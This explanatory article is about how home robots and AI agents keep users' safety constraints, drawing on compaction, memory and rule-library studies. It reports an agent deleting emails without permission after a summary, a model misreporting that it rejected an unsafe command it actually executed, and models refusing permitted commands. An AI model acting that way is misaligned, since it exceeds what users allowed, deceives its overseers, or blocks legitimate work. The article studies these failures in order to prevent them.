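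Removing a limit should not be too hard, because a parent who needs a code to fix every limit that is too broad may switch off the whole system. The check required to remove a limit should depend on what the limit protects. For example, one sentence can be enough to remove a rule that keeps the robot off the rug.

The argument also assumes that additions are harmless apart from some lost convenience. Some are not:

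- A parent says "stay out of the kitchen" while the robot is in the kitchen with the door closed. Every position it can reach is now forbidden, and the filter has no safe command to choose.
- A child says "don't leave this room", and the robot's charger is in another room. By evening the robot has a flat battery and can't bring anyone their medicine.
- A grandmother says "stay out of the bathroom" because she wants privacy. A week later she falls there and calls for the robot to bring her phone.

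In the third case, the addition was correct when she made it, and checking her words would not have found an error. The addition could still do as much harm as deleting the limit on the baby gate. If the harm from blocking help is also 20, the threshold for asking about an addition falls from 25% to 5%, the same as for a removal.

So the direction of an edit is a useful first guide to how dangerous it is, but the robot also has to work out the consequences. When it checks its routes under a new limit, it should confirm that it can still reach its charger, leave the room it is in, and get to the people it is supposed to help. If it can't, it should raise the problem at once: "I'll stay out of the bathroom. May I come in if you call for help?"

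The robot can still start enforcing an added constraint before it asks the question, because the person may be reacting to an immediate danger. It should wait for the answer before removing a constraint, since its old filter remains safe in the meantime. If the robot shut in the kitchen enforces the new limit at once, it has to stand still until somebody opens the door, which is acceptable on an empty floor.

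If the robot has stopped in the only doorway during a fire, or is pressing someone's arm against a wall, people don't have time to prove who they are or to choose among four kinds of revocation. They need a way to move the robot that bypasses the constraints, such as a release that lets anyone push it aside by hand. Because the release only lets the robot roll where a person pushes it, a child who pulled the release could not send the robot into the playroom on its own.

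## Keeping constraints across tasks and days

Once a parent has stated a limit and the robot has understood it, the parent expects it to hold tomorrow, after the robot has recharged, restarted and done a dozen other jobs. Software can keep the limit in four places:

| Place | How the robot recalls the limit | How the robot can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | A language model rereads the exchange at every turn | A summary replaces the exchange and leaves the limit out |
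| A text memory | Software searches its notes, or loads them all into the model's prompt | The search misses the note, or a newer note overwrites it |
| A library of rules or code | Software picks the rules that seem to apply, or the model reuses saved code | The software skips the rule, or the model writes new code that ignores it |
| The safety filter's settings | The filter checks every limit at each step | A restart clears the settings, or the robot's map shifts |

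### Limits that exist only in the conversation

A language model can take in only so much text at once, so when an exchange gets too long, the software usually has a model summarise it, then continues from the summary alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested how this affects instructions such as "don't act until I tell you to." They gave that instruction to an AI agent that was suggesting emails to delete. The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before the summary, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of them afterwards.

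The summary left out the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and 28 of the 30 violations happened in those. Even when the researchers repeated the instruction right after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

Across a larger set of tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. A separate program that copied the constraints out of the conversation and attached them to each summary kept over 90%.

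Prohibitions seem especially easy to lose. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that summaries of real coding-agent sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what not to touch roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent that forgets what it is building can check its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Similarly, a home robot can see the laundry basket in its gripper, but nothing in the hallway shows that a parent once told it to keep away from the gate.

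### Shortening the history without losing the rules

Shortening the message history can change a robot's behaviour even when the rules are kept. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) ran 40 sessions in which a language model controlled a humanoid robot through 100 commands. The model received five safety rules once, at the start. For example, the robot had to move at 30% speed or less when a person was within 1 m, and stop when a person was within 0.5 m. In half the sessions the model saw the full history, and in the other half it saw only the last 20 messages and a summary of the rest.

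The researchers counted violations of the rules separately from "behavioural issues", such as skipping a sensor check or refusing to move when slow movement was allowed. The averages per session were:

| Model | Issues: full history | Issues: short history | Violations: full history | Violations: short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 22.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
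| GPT-4o-mini | 78.6 | 45.8 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3 8B (run locally) | Nearly 100 | Nearly 100 | 31.2 | 10.2 |

Shortening the history cut behavioural issues by 42% to 57% for the three cloud models. One reason is that a long history keeps outdated information. With the full history, GPT-4o-mini sometimes refused commands for up to eight turns after the camera came back on, because it relied on the earlier report that the camera was off. This never happened with the short history.

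GPT-4o-mini's violations nearly doubled with the short history, though. Bajrami and colleagues suggest that this was because the model no longer had the early turns, which had established a pattern of checking every sensor. The increase may partly be chance, since violations varied widely between the five sessions with the full history (0, 6, 0, 13 and 0). When the researchers repeated the experiment in a physics simulation, the total was slightly lower with the short history (29) than with the full history (34).

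These models were small and well behind the current best, and most of the results come from text commands with invented sensor readings. The designers also wrote the rules, with exact thresholds, and put them in the system prompt, a block of text the software sends in full every time. A parent's spoken limit would normally be in the history, which the software shortens.

The robot's report of its actions can also be wrong. In one logged turn, GPT-4o-mini moved the robot at 50% speed while a person stood 0.6 m away, but replied that it had rejected the command.

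### Notes that the robot looks up

*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) presents DROC, an early system that stores people's corrections and retrieves them in later tasks. When someone interrupts the robot arm, a language model classifies the correction as concerning either the plan ("open the drawer first") or a movement ("a bit to the right"). After the task, the model extracts what might be useful again and stores it under the task's name. For a new task, the model selects earlier tasks with similar descriptions, then compares images of the objects, because a grip that works on a drawer with a knob may fail on one with a bar handle.

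DROC needed less than half as many corrections in the first round as a system that treated each correction as a new instruction, and few or none after two rounds. In new tasks that depended on earlier corrections about the plan, it needed an average of 0 to 0.67 corrections, depending on the type of knowledge, compared with 1 to 1.5 for a version that simply reused old plans. Three authors acted as the users in the movement tests, so people less familiar with the system might need to make more corrections.

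One fact that Zha and colleagues had the robot carry over to a new task was that the white shelf was full. That fact becomes false as soon as somebody takes a book away, and a system that retrieves it a week later will avoid a shelf that has room.

The robot system in *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a plain text file of each user's lasting preferences, with entries such as "diet: vegetarian". It does not store passing wishes such as "I don't want meat today". When a user changes a preference, the system replaces the old value, and when a user withdraws one, it deletes the entry.

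In one test, a user described a sandwich preference, the researchers restarted the program, and the user then asked only for a sandwich. The robot chose the right action in all 24 subtasks, such as adding the lettuce. After the user changed the preference, it was right in 20 of 24. A sandwich takes three or four subtasks, so the 24 probably came from six to eight sandwiches, and one or two failed updates could explain all four errors. Still, the robot followed the revised preference less reliably than the original. A mistake in this test would only put the wrong ingredient in a sandwich.

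CarryOn loads every user's file each time, which is practical while the files are short. With a larger memory, the software has to search. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Astribot Team, 2026) describes an assistant that searches its notes by meaning and reads only the passages that seem relevant. This suits a preference for sugar-free drinks, which a request for afternoon tea would naturally bring up. But the search may miss a safety constraint such as "stay away from the baby gate" when the request is "Take the laundry to the bedroom", because the two have little in common even if the route runs right past the gate.

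Software may also delete notes to save space. *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes a robot memory in which a language model decides what will matter later and deletes the rest. This shrank the memory by 45%, and the robot still answered questions about the past as accurately as before. The system learns what to keep when users complain about forgotten details. But users would notice a forgotten safety limit only after the robot had broken it, for example by driving too close to a toddler, so designers should exempt constraints from any automatic forgetting.

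### Libraries of code and rules

A correction can also become code. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a program for each task and turns the user's corrections into "skills", short guides with sample code. One user told the robot to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf. The resulting skill has the arm move down until it detects resistance and only then open the gripper. The system loads the entire skill library before writing each new program, so it doesn't rely on a search that could miss a skill.

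Six people taught the system to place a cup on a table and then a pasta box on a shelf. The robot needed an average of 0.83 corrections per trial when it could reuse the skills saved from the cup task, compared with 4.67 without them. With no further corrections, it placed the box for four of the six people when it had their saved skills, and for none when it didn't. The two failures with saved skills were for people who had given only one correction in the cup task. A robot that happens to do well on one task may therefore receive few corrections and learn little for the next.

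These skills help the robot succeed at its task, and people notice failures such as a dropped box. But if the model wrote a new program that ignored a skill about keeping away from the gate, the robot would still complete the task, and people might not notice.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, keep safety rules in an explicit library and try to work out which ones apply to each task. Their software converts the task and a description of the scene into a list of numbers, and does the same for every rule. An ordinary search would pick the rules whose numbers are most similar to the task's. The researchers instead trained a small network that draws a boundary for each task and applies the rules on one side of it:

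signed distance = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖

Here x represents the rule, and the network calculates w and b from the task and scene. A rule applies if its distance is positive. In principle, the network can learn that a rule about electronics applies to moving a glass of water near a laptop.

The researchers tested both methods on 150 new combinations of task and scene, with 93 rules in the library. Similarity search found 24% of the rules that applied, and the trained network found 37%. The network picked exactly the right set in four of the 150 cases, and similarity search never did.

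A second model, the inspector, therefore checks each plan before the robot carries it out. The best version judged 97.7% of plans correctly as safe or unsafe. When the inspector identifies a missing rule and another model approves it, the software adds the rule to the library:

new library = old library ∪ new rules

Like Santos and colleagues' failure set, this library only grows. A rule can still drop out of use, because the software retrains the network whenever the inspector rejects a rule the network picked. After enough rejections, the rule might stay in the library but never apply. A parent who opened the library would see the baby gate rule and reasonably assume the robot was following it.

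Wu and colleagues also let the system learn from 50 scenes in a row. People judged 30% of its plans safe and complete at the first stage, then 40%, 20%, 20% and 50% at the later ones. Each stage had ten scenes, which is too few to show steady improvement.

A household with 40 constraints doesn't need this kind of selection, because the whole list fits easily in a prompt and a safety filter can check all of it.

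### The filter's own settings

The robot doesn't have to recall a limit in the safety filter, because the filter applies it at every step, whether the robot is carrying laundry or looking for its charger. The filter is fast enough to do this, whereas the cloud models in Bajrami and colleagues' tests typically took 3.7 to 5.9 seconds to handle a command. The researchers recommend leaving hard limits to simpler software that doesn't depend on a language model.

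The filter's weakness is that it stores a forbidden region only as map coordinates, without recording what the region means, and those coordinates can shift. On the Astribot robots, position tracking resets each time the navigation software starts, so it no longer lines up with the saved map. To fix this, Astribot Team has an operator drive the robot to a known spot, where the software calculates the correction and applies it to every saved place.

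Suppose a home robot skips this step and its map is off by 0.3 m. With a margin of 0.5 m, it might pass only 0.2 m from the bars, within the toddler's reach, while recording a distance of 0.5 m.

The robot should therefore keep a written record of each constraint outside both the conversation and the filter, and rebuild the filter's regions from those records each time it starts. It should stay on its charger until its position is reliable and every active record has a matching entry in the filter. It should report any active record that has no matching entry.

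### The baby gate over a month

On 2 March, a parent tells the robot, "Stay away from the baby gate, she can reach through the bars." The record already has fields for the object, the margin and any speed limit. To last, it needs six more:

| Field | Value | Case it handles |
|---|---|---|
| Source utterance | The parent's exact words | A second gate: the reason helps show whether it is dangerous too |
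| Speaker | The parent, identified by phone | A guest who wants an exception |
| Place | Playroom doorway, with a photo of the gate | The gate moves |
| Condition | Day and night, gate open or closed, whoever gives the task | A guest who wants an exception |
| Date | 2 March | A second gate: it arrived after the parent spoke |
| Review date | 30 March | The child outgrows the gate |

On 9 March, the parents move the gate to the kitchen doorway. A record with only a place would fail, just as a zone drawn on a map does. With the photo, the robot can recognise the gate and detect that its place no longer matches the record. The robot should immediately add a limit at the kitchen and keep the one at the playroom until a parent says otherwise, since the toddler may still play there.

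Replacing an old record with a new one is error-prone. When Wang, Liu and colleagues moved objects in simulation, their software both recorded the new location and removed the old one in only 153 of 176 trials. This is another reason to add the new limit before removing the old one.

On 16 March, the parents put a second baby gate, a wooden one, at the top of the stairs. If the software files constraints under the object's name and keeps only the latest value, as CarryOn does with preferences, a new limit for "baby gate" could erase the first gate's limit. To prevent this, each record needs its own identifier.

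The date shows that on 2 March the parent could not have meant the wooden gate. The reason may still apply to the wooden gate, so the robot should keep its distance from both gates and ask, "Can she reach through the new gate on the stairs as well?"

On 23 March, the child's aunt visits and asks the robot to fetch a toy from the playroom. CarryOn instructs its planner to use only facts about the person making the request, and to let a new request override the stored profile for that task. These rules make sense for sandwiches, but they would remove the parent's limit on the gate whenever somebody else gives the order. A household's safety constraints should therefore not be part of anyone's personal profile.

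The robot can check the speaker field to see whom to ask. If the parent agrees, the robot should store the exception as a separate record that expires when the robot leaves the playroom, and keep the original record unchanged. If the exception exists only in the conversation, it could last longer than intended, because a summary might keep "fetch toys from the playroom" and drop "just this once". In one of Wang, Zhang and colleagues' email sessions, the summary turned a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional emails and spam.

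On **30 March**, the parents take down the gate because the child has learned to climb over it, and they put it in the laundry cupboard. Nobody thinks to tell the robot. Because the limit moves with the gate, the robot now refuses to go near the cupboard, and the parents may not connect this with an instruction from four weeks ago.

On the review date, the robot says, "On 2 March you asked me to stay away from the baby gate because she could reach through the bars. Should I keep doing that?" People tend to approve what a robot proposes, so an automatic "yes" to the question should keep the limit. If nobody answers, the limit stays. If the parent says no, the robot treats the answer as a request to remove a safety constraint and carries out whatever check that requires.

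### Choosing review dates

Designers may prefer constraints that expire automatically, because this keeps the list short without asking users anything. Expiry is reasonable for a constraint about a wet floor, which dries on its own, but a limit that protects a child should not end just because a date has passed.

Reviewing every constraint often would bring back approval fatigue. If the robot asked about 40 constraints every four weeks, the parents would get 520 questions a year. At 7.9 seconds each, the average time per prompt in Yan's study, answering them would take more than an hour, and most of the confirmations would be pointless. If only four constraints depend on the child's growth, the robot could ask about those every four weeks and the other 36 once a year. That would reduce the total to 88 questions, or about 12 minutes.

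Events can also trigger a review. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes that a robot store the source and time of each safety memory, and check the memory again when the robot's sensors, the rules or its surroundings change. The robot could ask about the baby gate before the review date if it has not seen the gate for a week, or if the limit suddenly blocks a job it used to do. In this example, the trip to the laundry cupboard would have prompted the question.

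### Testing whether a constraint lasts

None of these experiments followed a spoken safety limit through weeks in a home. The tests of memory covered a program restart, a few repetitions of a task or a move to a similar one. A designer can put a month's worth of disturbance into an afternoon:

1. State the limit and measure how close the robot comes to the gate.
2. Give it a hundred unrelated commands, enough to force at least one summary.
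3. Switch it off, carry it to another room and switch it on again.
4. Move the gate, and have a different person send the robot past it.
5. Measure the distance again.

The designer should check the stored record, the filter's settings and the measured distance separately. If the record is right but the filter has no matching entry, the fault is in loading the record into the filter. If both are right and the robot still passes too close to the gate, the map or the gate's outline is probably wrong. Asking the robot whether it remembers the limit is a test of the record only.
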